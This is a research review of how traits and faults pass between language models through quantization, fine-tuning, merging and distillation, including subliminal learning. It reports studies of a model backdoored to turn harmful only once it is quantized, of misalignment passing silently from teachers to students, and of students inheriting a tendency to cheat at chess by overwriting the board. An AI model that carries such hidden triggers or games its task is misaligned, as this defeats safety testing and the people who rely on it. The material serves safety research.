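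In 2024, Hong and colleagues published *Decoding Compressed Trust*, an early broad comparison that applied five compression methods to three leading models and tested eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. Models quantized to 4 bits stayed about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization even improved some scores for ethics and fairness. Trustworthiness fell sharply at 3 bits. Pruning did serious damage even when it removed only half of the weights.

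More recent results cast doubt on treating 4 bits as generally safe. Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized versions of four models in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (2025). They found that quantization could weaken safety whether developers applied it after training or accounted for it during training. No method was consistently the safest across models, tests and numbers of bits, so a good result for one compressed model is weak evidence that another is safe.

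A compressed model can also lose far more ability than its seller suggests. Willison reports competition results in which gpt-oss-120b got its lowest score, 36.7%, when run by CompactifAI, a host that sells highly compressed models and advertises that they "retain original accuracy". Short tests may miss this kind of damage. Kimi recommends a mathematics test with very long answers because it reveals quantization errors that short tests don't.

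Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at full precision but harmfully once a user quantizes it by rounding its weights. A safety test of the original weights would miss this, so the compressed version needs its own test, even if the person who compressed it added no data and intended no change in behaviour.

### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights on purpose, but its effects often extend beyond the subject of the training data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples, with small changes at each step. After one pass through them, their test could usually detect a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia passages. This happens because different inputs share weights, as in the two-weight example, where training on the input (1, 1) also changed the output on (0, 1).

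Refusals can change in the same way. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that harmless training data could weaken them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, then gave them harmful requests and had another model rate the replies. The share with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models had lost only part of their caution, but a company that fine-tuned its customer-service model on similar data would have had no reason to expect any loss.

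Later studies suggest that how much safety a model loses depends on how developers train it. Kim and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor training settings cause much of the damage. They reduced unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, without making the model less useful, by choosing better values for the step size, the number of examples per step and the number of steps. Keeping a running average of the weights during training also helped, because it kept the model closer to its starting point.

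The data used for the earlier safety training matters too. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung and colleagues found that refusals were more fragile when the new training data closely resembled the data used to train the model to refuse. This fits the theory, because a model tends to use the same weights for similar inputs. It also means a developer can't judge the risk from the new data alone.

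Developers can also deliberately remove a trait by fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, censors many political questions about China, even when users run it on their own computers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. In 97.3% of cases it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the rest it refused outright.

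The American company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove this censorship and released the result as R1-1776. The company identified about 300 censored topics and put together 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Naseh and colleagues gave R1-1776 their 10,030 prompts and found no censorship in its answers. Perplexity says the new model kept R1's reasoning ability. R1's distilled students also lost nearly all of the censorship.

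Retraining the model to discuss censored topics didn't make it more reliable than its predecessor. The researchers also obtained uncensored answers from the original R1 and used GPT-4.1 to compare their accuracy with that of R1-1776's answers. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer as the more accurate in 58% of cases and R1-1776's in 42%. According to GPT-4.1, one of R1-1776's answers wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. R1 had evidently kept a good deal of knowledge about the topics it censored.

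The result also can't show whether R1-1776 still refuses dangerous requests. The researchers removed every prompt that any of three other models flagged as unsafe from their collection, to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. Their prompts therefore measure only the trait that Perplexity set out to remove. Qi and colleagues' results are a reason to test safety refusals as well.

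### Merging two models

Merging makes a new model from two or more existing ones without further training. In the simplest method, each weight in the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in its parents:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,W_A + \lambda\,W_B$$

Here $\lambda$ is parent B's share. If a weight is 2 in parent A and 3 in parent B, a share of 0.25 gives 2.25. The parents must have the same design. They usually also need a common ancestor, because otherwise the average would combine unrelated numbers. Models fine-tuned from the same original normally keep enough of its arrangement of weights for the average to work.

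A merged model can inherit a parent's faults along with its skills. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that popular merging methods passed on unsafe behaviour when one of the parents was poorly aligned. They got safer models by including safety examples in the data used to choose the mixing proportions. Someone who chooses the proportions only for the best score in mathematics or medicine may weaken the safer parent's refusals without noticing.

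Arithmetic on weights can restore safety too. In a 2024 paper, *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated the difference in weights between a safe model and a less safe version of it, then added this difference to models that had become less safe during fine-tuning. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models where fine-tuning had trained only a small set of added weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% where it had changed all the weights. The repaired models kept most of their new skills, so at least in these models, much of the lost safety could be restored separately by adding a direction in the weights.

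The largest published example of merging is from the German company TNG Technology Consulting. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) combined two DeepSeek models, each with 671 billion weights. One parent was R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The other was V3-0324, which gives shorter answers and is a March 2025 update of DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3. Both descend from V3, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

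The researchers merged R1 and V3-0324 in different proportions, and almost all of the resulting models worked well. General reasoning scores rose gradually as R1's share increased, but answer length rose steeply when the two shares were almost equal. The use of a closing tag changed even more abruptly. R1 writes this tag to mark the end of its reasoning, and V3-0324 doesn't. When the researchers started each answer with the opening tag, models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually wrote the closing tag, and those with a smaller share generally didn't.

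A smooth change in the weights can produce such a jump because the model converts scores into probabilities nonlinearly. Suppose the model can choose only between the closing tag and one other token, and the tag's score relative to that token rises by 0.4 for each percentage point of R1, reaching zero at 50.4%. The tag's probability would be about 2% with an R1 share of 40% and about 98% with a share of 60%. A refusal often depends on a few early tokens, so it might appear or vanish just as suddenly. If so, a safety test at one mixing proportion would not reliably predict the behaviour of a model with a slightly different one.

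TNG's first released model, R1T Chimera, combines parts of its two parents, DeepSeek's R1 and V3-0324, instead of averaging them. Both parents contain many small sub-networks called experts, and a router chooses 8 out of 256 of them for each token. The Chimera takes all of these routed experts from R1 and everything else from V3-0324, including the router, the experts that process every token and the attention layers, which relate each token to the earlier text. It reasons about as well as R1 but has some of V3-0324's brevity, using about 40% fewer tokens than R1.

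An earlier experiment had suggested that this ability came from the routed experts. The researchers averaged the parents equally in the parts of the network where the two differed by more than a chosen threshold, and left the rest as in V3-0324. Scores stayed stable until the threshold was high enough to exclude many of R1's routed experts, then declined.

In July 2025 the company released a successor that added a third parent, R1-0528, a newer version of R1. TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025) describes the new model as about 20% faster than R1 and better on difficult science and mathematics questions, though not quite as good as R1-0528. The new model also uses its reasoning tags consistently, which the company calls a major improvement on the first Chimera.

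The Chimera's parents probably differ in censorship as well. Naseh and colleagues found that the original V3, from December 2024, censored about 13% of the 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. V3-0324 is a later version and may behave differently. Klagges and colleagues tested the Chimera on mathematics, programming and general questions, but not on refusals or censorship. The Chimera should have inherited most of R1's censorship if that depends mainly on the routed experts, but it may be closer to V3-0324 if the attention layers or the router matter more.

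## How closely students match their teachers' predictions

The most direct test of copying is to give teacher and student the same inputs and compare their outputs. Researchers use "fidelity" to mean how closely the two models' outputs match, and "accuracy" to mean how closely a model's outputs match the correct answers. Students often become about as accurate as their teachers but still answer a noticeable share of inputs differently.

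### Two measures of fidelity

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs for which teacher and student give the highest probability to the same output. Average divergence is the mean KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{top}_T(x_i) = \text{top}_S(x_i)\big] \qquad \text{divergence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(p_T(x_i)\,\|\,p_S(x_i)\big)$$

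Here $n$ is the number of inputs $x_i$, $\text{top}_T$ and $\text{top}_S$ are the teacher's and student's most probable outputs, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) used both measures in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, and *The Distributional View of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) still uses them for small language models.

Suppose a teacher and a student each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If they miss the same 20 questions and give the same wrong answers, their agreement is 100%. If the student misses a different 20, they disagree on 40 questions and their agreement is 60%.

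High agreement doesn't prove copying either. A model with 95% accuracy and another with 75% must agree on at least 70% of questions, even if they were trained separately. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher. If this second student agrees with the first teacher about as often as that teacher's own student does, the agreement comes mostly from both models being right.

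Measuring divergence can show differences between students that top-token agreement misses. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compared a language model after SFT with one after on-policy distillation. The SFT model agreed with the teacher's top token slightly more often (94.25% of the time against 93.82%), but its probabilities were further from the teacher's (0.0172 against 0.0147 on a symmetric measure related to KL divergence).

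### Students that could match their teachers but didn't

Stanton and colleagues concentrated on self-distillation, in which the student has the same design as the teacher. Such a student has enough capacity to match its teacher perfectly, because the two could have identical weights. A perfect copy would have the same accuracy as the teacher, but on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the student was right 75.3% of the time and the teacher 74.8%. They agreed on only 85.5% of the test images.

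In an easier case, a small network trained on enough images of handwritten digits agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time. A larger network's agreement stayed below 80% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, even when the researchers added computer-generated images to the training data. Networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative agreed with their teachers 86.5% of the time.

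One possible cause of the mismatch was that the training data left open how the student should respond to new images. The researchers tested this by distilling an ensemble of five networks, whose predictions were averaged, into one network and varying the training images. With ordinary cropping and flipping, the student agreed with the ensemble on 84.5% of new images. The best of the more elaborate methods, which blended pairs of images, raised this to 86%. In another test, they split the CIFAR-100 image dataset in half, trained teachers on one half, and trained students on the other half or on both. The best agreement was still about 85%, so better data helped only a little.

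The larger problem was that students did not match their teachers even on the images they trained on. With heavy rotation, flipping and colour changes, agreement on the training images fell to about 60% in self-distillation. More varied images gave the student more information about the teacher but also made the teacher harder to match.

The researchers then studied a smaller network, using ordinary cropping and flipping of the training images. Agreement between student and teacher on the training data was 78.95% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. Switching to the Adam optimizer lowered agreement.

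The researchers also started the student from a weighted average of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's share of the average was 0.25 or less, training settled on a poor solution. At 0.375, the student's agreement with the teacher jumped to almost 100%. The student was therefore able to match the teacher almost exactly, but gradient descent found that solution only from a starting point fairly close to it.

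Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. Agreement on new images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start. This limits what the theorem about shared starting weights can predict for teachers like these, which trained for many passes from random weights. A lightly fine-tuned language model is likely to be much closer to its starting point, so the result doesn't rule out strong transfer between such models.

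### Where the gains come from

If students don't match their teachers, copying might have little to do with why distillation helps. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* by varying the amount of training data. For each amount, they trained one student on the teacher's probabilities and an identical one on the correct labels. Distillation raised accuracy from 74.4% to 76.5% with all of CIFAR-100, and from 35.4% to 60.8% with a tenth of the data.

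The gain in accuracy rose with the gain in agreement across datasets and amounts of data, although agreement never reached 100%. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore revise the earlier conclusion, arguing that most of distillation's benefit goes along with closer imitation but that perfect imitation is unnecessary. Their evidence is a correlation, so it can't prove that imitation causes the benefit. It may explain why earlier experiments found such a weak link between the two, because distillation has little benefit when students train on the full data.

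*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) covers more than 4,000 trained models and uses stricter controls. One control started from the same weights as the teacher but learned from the correct labels, with the examples in a different order. Another used the distillation procedure but replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information about the teacher.

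This uninformative control often gave the best accuracy. On photographs of house numbers it reached 95.7%, against 95.4% for the best distilled students, and on spoken commands 89.2% against 88.7%. Softer targets can evidently help a network even if it learns nothing from a teacher, but they don't explain all of distillation's gains. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, real distillation did better, with 58.3% of characters correct against 57.8%. When Lanzillotta and colleagues used a tenth of CIFAR-100, softened labels without a teacher added only 0.4 points, while distillation added 25.

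In one experiment on photographs, distillation barely increased agreement with the teacher. The control with the same starting weights agreed with the teacher on 84.7% of test images, and the student did on 84.9%. The teacher had learned its training images almost perfectly, so its probabilities for those images were nearly identical to the correct labels and gave the student little else to copy. When the researchers trained the teacher on altered images, which left it less certain, distillation raised agreement from 80.4% to 86.4%.

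### Teachers' errors

Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured agreement separately for inputs that the teacher got right and wrong. In the Shakespeare model, distillation raised agreement by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only a little over 2 where it was right. This is partly because competent models already share most of the teacher's correct answers, so agreement there had less room to rise. The students also became more accurate overall.

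The training target helps explain the errors. These students learned from a mixture of the correct label and the teacher's probabilities, with a weight $\alpha$ on the teacher:

$$\text{target}(k) = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\,p_T(k)$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. If the teacher gives 60% to a wrong answer and 40% to the right one, a teacher weight of 0.5 sets the student's targets at 30% for the wrong answer and 70% for the right one. A weight of 0.9 sets them at 54% and 46%, so a student that matches them will give the wrong answer the higher probability, as the teacher does.

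The researchers tested whether a student would copy a specific fault by replacing every "the" in one teacher's training text with "tha". They then counted the models' completions of "th" in ordinary text. The table gives the average counts for students and the control, along with transfer ratios that use the control as the baseline for both teacher and student.

| Model | "tha" | "the" | Transfer ratio for "tha" |
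|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the planted error | 454 | 285 | – |
| Control without this teacher | 106 | 665 | – |
| Student, teacher weight 0.1 | 106 | 676 | 0.00 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.5 | 199 | 583 | 0.27 |
| Student, teacher weight 0.9 | 436 | 344 | 0.95 |

Students of the same teacher picked up almost all of its fault or none of it, depending on how much weight the teacher's probabilities had in training. The fault appeared directly in the teacher's probabilities after "th", so the experiment tests ordinary imitation rather than subliminal learning.

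Results from particle physics suggest that copied errors needn't outweigh the benefits of distillation. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) distilled models that identify which particles produced jets, the sprays of debris from collisions. Distillation reduced divergence from the teacher in all 30 pairs of models, by more than half on average, and removed many more mistakes than it added. The exception was a group of jets from top quarks on which the teacher was least confident and wrong about half the time. Students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on these jets, and distillation made students more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

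### Style, knowledge and reasoning in language models

A language model makes a prediction at every token, so small differences add up. If two models agree on 94% of tokens and the matches are independent, the chance that they agree on 100 tokens in a row is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Many of the differences will be harmless changes in wording. For this reason, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) treats next-token agreement as only a local measure and compares complete responses instead.

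Comparing only final answers ignores how the model reached them. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Small students agreed with a 14-billion-parameter teacher on up to 94.5% of answers in one set of simple arithmetic problems. But students whose written reasoning was closer to the teacher's were not reliably better at mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the rank correlation between similarity of reasoning and performance was 0.01.

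People can also mistake a similar style for similar ability. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as at least equal to ChatGPT's. But training on these conversations did not improve the base models' scores on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes lowered them.

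The students were hybrids: they had copied ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure but mostly kept their own knowledge. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. Using a larger base model improved the students much more than adding imitation data did.

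Narrow imitation worked much better. ChatGPT wrote 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in one of the tests, and students trained on them improved sharply, coming close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Whether an ability transferred depended heavily on whether the training data included examples that used it.

In 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller models on long solutions from a stronger one. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) credits DeepSeek with first showing that this kind of distillation could greatly improve the smaller models' reasoning. It is now the main way to teach small models to reason at length, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026).

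*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) argues that students mainly learn patterns of work, such as dividing a problem into parts and carrying a long argument through, and apply them to knowledge they already have. Their success therefore doesn't mean that they absorb everything their teachers know. In the paper's experiments, the correctness of the example solutions was not the main limit on what students learned. If this account is right, imitating a reasoning model's way of working is useful in itself, whereas imitating ChatGPT's style mostly made answers look better.

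Students can copy long reasoning without learning when it is worthwhile. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that distilled models were consistently less efficient than the models they started from, using about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) offers a way to separate the parts of such a hybrid. It compares the probabilities that the teacher and the original student assign to each sentence the distilled model writes. If the teacher's probability is much higher, the sentence probably comes from distillation, and if the original student's is much higher, it is probably left over from before distillation.

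### What agreement scores can show about safety

Average scores are poor evidence about rare behaviour. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test requests are harmful. The teacher refuses all 10, while the student answers them but matches the teacher on the other 9,990. The two still agree on 99.9% of requests.

Average divergence also barely rises when a student stops refusing harmful requests. If the teacher refuses a harmful request with 99% probability and the student with 1%, the divergence on that request is about 4.5, which is very large. But if only one request in 1,000 is harmful, this difference adds just 0.0045 to the average. In the ImageNet experiment, the average divergence between a teacher and a student of equal accuracy was 0.217, about 48 times as much.

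Top-1 agreement can hide a loss of refusals even on harmful requests. If a teacher begins a refusal 40% of the time and its student 5%, both are most likely to comply, so their predictions count as a match. Over 1,000 such requests, the teacher would refuse about 400 and the student about 50. Low overall agreement can be equally misleading, since a student may word most of its answers differently and still refuse everything its teacher refuses.

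A useful safety test therefore measures the behaviour itself, on enough requests that should trigger it. If a student wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests, a test with 10 such requests has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, while a test with 300 has about a 5% chance. Mason-Williams and colleagues recommend checking a teacher's faults before distillation and reporting agreement separately for its right and wrong answers. The equivalent for refusals is to separate the harmful requests the teacher refuses from those it answers, since a student that also answers the second group has copied a fault.

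## Planted traits when teacher and student share a base model

Researchers can test whether a particular trait passes from teacher to student by planting it in the teacher. They give one copy of a model, the teacher, a habit that is easy to count, such as naming owls as its favourite animal. They then train a second copy, the student, on the teacher's output and count how often it names owls. Subliminal learning occurs when the student begins to name owls even though the output it was trained on has nothing to do with them.

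### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the teacher is an ordinary chat model. Its system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, states that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask this teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and ask it in many wordings what its favourite animal is.

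The researchers compare this student with the original model and with a control student trained on lists that the original model wrote without a system prompt. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control students. Students also picked up the preference from program code.

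Misalignment, a more worrying trait, also passed from teacher to student. The researchers made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning a model on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated, but a student trained on those lists still became misaligned. The same happened when the student was trained on the teacher's written reasoning about mathematics problems, even though the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

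The researchers checked whether the filters had missed any reference to the trait. They asked other language models to classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait from them, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably found the trait.

Cloud and colleagues also devised the digit-network experiment described earlier, in which a student learns to read digits without training on any.

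The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed students built from GPT-4.1 nano but not students built from Qwen2.5. Preferences did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved weights. This pattern fits the theorem about shared starting weights and suggests that the lists contain a signal that affects only models closely related to the teacher.

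### Which tokens carry the trait

One early explanation was token entanglement. A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions to represent them, so making "owl" more likely may also make an unrelated number, such as 087, more likely. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by training students only on tokens without such links, and the students still picked up the teacher's preference.

They traced the effect to divergence tokens instead. Given the same prompt and the same list so far, an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write the same next token at most positions. Divergence tokens are the few on which they would differ. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that training on these tokens alone preserved the transfer, and that ignoring them weakened it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the same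 result more strongly, saying that ignoring these tokens removed the effect altogether.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* also measured how unevenly the signal is spread across the tokens in an answer. It compared each token's probability under a biased prompt with its probability under a neutral one. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67% of the total difference in data from owl-loving teachers and 71% in data from malicious ones.

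If so few tokens carry the trait, removing them might be a good defence. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compared several ways of choosing what to remove, and divergence tokens worked best for most animals and models. But finding divergence tokens takes a second teacher with a different preference, which a developer can't build without knowing which trait to look for.

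### A direction inside the model

Divergence tokens show where the trait is in the data, but not how training on a few unusual numbers makes the student prefer owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to imitate it. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers. Researchers can often change a language model's behaviour by adding one to its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text.

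They calculate the teacher's vector by comparing activations $h$ under two system prompts, averaged over many requests $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[h(\text{"You love cats"}, x) - h(\text{neutral}, x)\big]$$

A simplified example shows how such a vector could pass from teacher to student through numbers. Suppose that raising one activation by 1 adds 3 to the model's score for "cat" and, by an accident of training, 0.1 to its score for "654". The teacher's prompt raises this activation by 1. Filtering removes every "cat" from the teacher's output, but "654" still appears slightly more often than it would without the prompt. The student can match the teacher by raising the same activation by 1, which also raises its score for "cat" by 3, even though the word never appeared in the training data. In an unrelated model, the activation that favours "654" would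 probably be unrelated to cats, so the same data would not pass on the preference.

Blank and colleagues tested each link in this chain, mainly on Qwen2.5 7B. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the system prompt, the teacher's lists passed on almost none of the preference. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, the lists did pass it on. Training also shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's vector. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference, and the rest is still unexplained.

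The theory also predicts which traits won't pass from teacher to student. For 16 animals, the researchers added the teacher's vector to the untrained model and counted how often it named the animal. In Qwen, this rate had a correlation of 0.75 with the rate in trained students. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the untrained model, and students didn't acquire those preferences. The peacock vector worked well on the untrained model, but students showed the preference only after ten passes through the data instead of two. Random vectors also passed from teacher to student, but they produced no recognisable trait. A student may therefore learn something from its teacher without any visible change in its behaviour.

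*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) supports one part of this account and disputes another. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the effect depended on links in meaning between numbers and animals, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the change in preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, which suggests that the links are accidental.

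However, Hadley and Gultepe found the teacher's vector only in students whose teachers had received a steering vector. Students of prompted teachers picked up the preference equally well or better without any such match. The choice of vector may explain part of the conflict, because Hadley and Gultepe built theirs from requests to describe an animal, not from the prompt about loving it. But they also tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers, and that failed too. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) also found the teacher's vector in students of steered teachers. The evidence for steering-vector distillation is therefore stronger for steered teachers than for prompted ones.

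Some skills seem too complex for a single steering vector to capture. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The teacher then answered 11,000 everyday instructions, and the researchers removed anything related to letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers reached 59.8%, a transfer ratio of 0.48. The best steering vector the researchers found for the task reached 48.8%. When the correct count was above 10, a range absent from the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model was never right.

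That student did so well partly because training changed only the attention layers of both models, which is not normal practice. When training changed every kind of layer, the ratio was 0.24. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, gained nothing from the Qwen teacher's answers, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

### Training settings that strengthen the effect

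Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each table of weights $W$ as it is and trains two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + BA$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$. In a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers separately, while a rank-1 adapter has only 8,000 numbers to adjust.

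Nief and colleagues found that preferences transferred best at middle LoRA ranks and not at all with full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam. If these results held generally, developers could avoid the problem by choosing a different training method.

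*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the limits depend on the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every adapter rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

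A low rank is a form of regularization, which limits how freely a model can fit its training data. Developers often use regularization to stop fine-tuning from changing unrelated behaviour, but here it helped the student acquire the teacher's preference. With 10,000 lists, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference. Adding a penalty on large adapter weights made it acquire the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student.

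More data also helped. With 500,000 different lists, the preference passed strongly at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning. At the higher ranks, repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times had less effect than using 25,800 different lists twice. Plain gradient descent also worked once the student had 100,000 different lists.

Feng and colleagues suspect that regularization favours simple solutions. In the example with cats and 654, a student with millions of adjustable weights can memorise individual lists or raise the score of "654" alone. A more limited student has to account for all the lists with one small change, and the change that the teacher's prompt made is a good candidate. This explanation is still a hypothesis. The 87% figure is close to an upper limit because the researchers reported each student at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference.

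An experiment with the digit network supports the same conclusion. Kitkana and Arora tested liminal training, a proposed defence that penalises a student for moving away from the original model's outputs, especially early in training. It slowed the student's learning, but final accuracy on digits was still 49%, compared with 55% without the penalty. Earlier work had reported that the method suppressed planted traits in small language models.

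A single test of the student can also miss a trait that appears readily in another setting. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on data from a teacher with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but brought the teacher's animal into everyday answers.

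### Green instead of emerald

A student can also acquire a trait that resembles the teacher's without being the same. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities, and then measured how the student's preference for all 30 had changed. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they calculated

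$$\text{gain}(z, z') = \text{average of } \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(z')}{p_{\text{before}}(z')}$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the student's probabilities of giving that answer before and after training. A gain of 0.7 means that the probability has roughly doubled.

Training a student on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The result was more extreme for vermilion, where the student's gain over a control student was 10.89 for "red", 6.21 for "scarlet" and only 0.16 for "vermilion". Testing only for vermilion would have shown almost no transfer, even though the student had become far more likely to choose red.

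The researchers made 900 such comparisons across several models and types of data. In 75.3% of them, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait, and in 56.4% an answer from the same group, such as another shade of red, gained more. The teacher's exact trait still came first in about a quarter of cases, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance.

The resemblance develops during training. Early on, the student's preferences shifted in much the same way whichever colour the teacher preferred. The original model nearly always chose blue, and after 43 steps the student had become less likely to answer "blue" with 29 of the 30 teachers. In the experiment with reds, the probabilities of "red", "crimson", "scarlet" and "vermilion" then rose together until about step 50, after which "red" and "scarlet" became more likely than "vermilion".

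A student can apparently also inherit just one of two traits that its teacher has equally strongly. Some teachers had two favourite colours. When the two colours shifted the teacher's activations in opposing directions, the student became more likely than a control to name one colour and less likely to name the other in 58% of pairs. When the directions were similar, this happened in only 22%.

A student that starts naming owls may have learned to prefer them, or just to mention them more readily. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most teachers in these experiments like the animal in question, so the results can't distinguish between the two. As one piece of evidence for a real preference, Blank and colleagues report that a student that has learned to love cats never names them as its least favourite animal.

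### Bad advice, cheating and deleted files

Researchers have also planted harmful traits. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teachers to give harmful answers in one type of task, such as financial advice or medical tutoring. The students started from the original, well-behaved model and trained only on harmless prompts, but still became partly misaligned. This happened even with on-policy distillation, where there is no teacher-written text to filter.

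The researchers then kept the same teacher and changed the data, for example to mathematics problems or answers written by another model. The data affected how misaligned the student became, but the teacher determined where the misalignment was strongest. If a teacher had learned to give bad advice, its student was most misaligned on tasks similar to giving advice. Distillation from an aligned teacher reversed the misalignment.

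Dubiński and colleagues planted a tendency to cheat at chess. In their test, a model plays against a chess program that it can beat only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They used a steering vector to make the teacher cheat in nearly every game, then trained students on the teacher's number lists and token probabilities. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students whose teachers had no steering vector or a random one.

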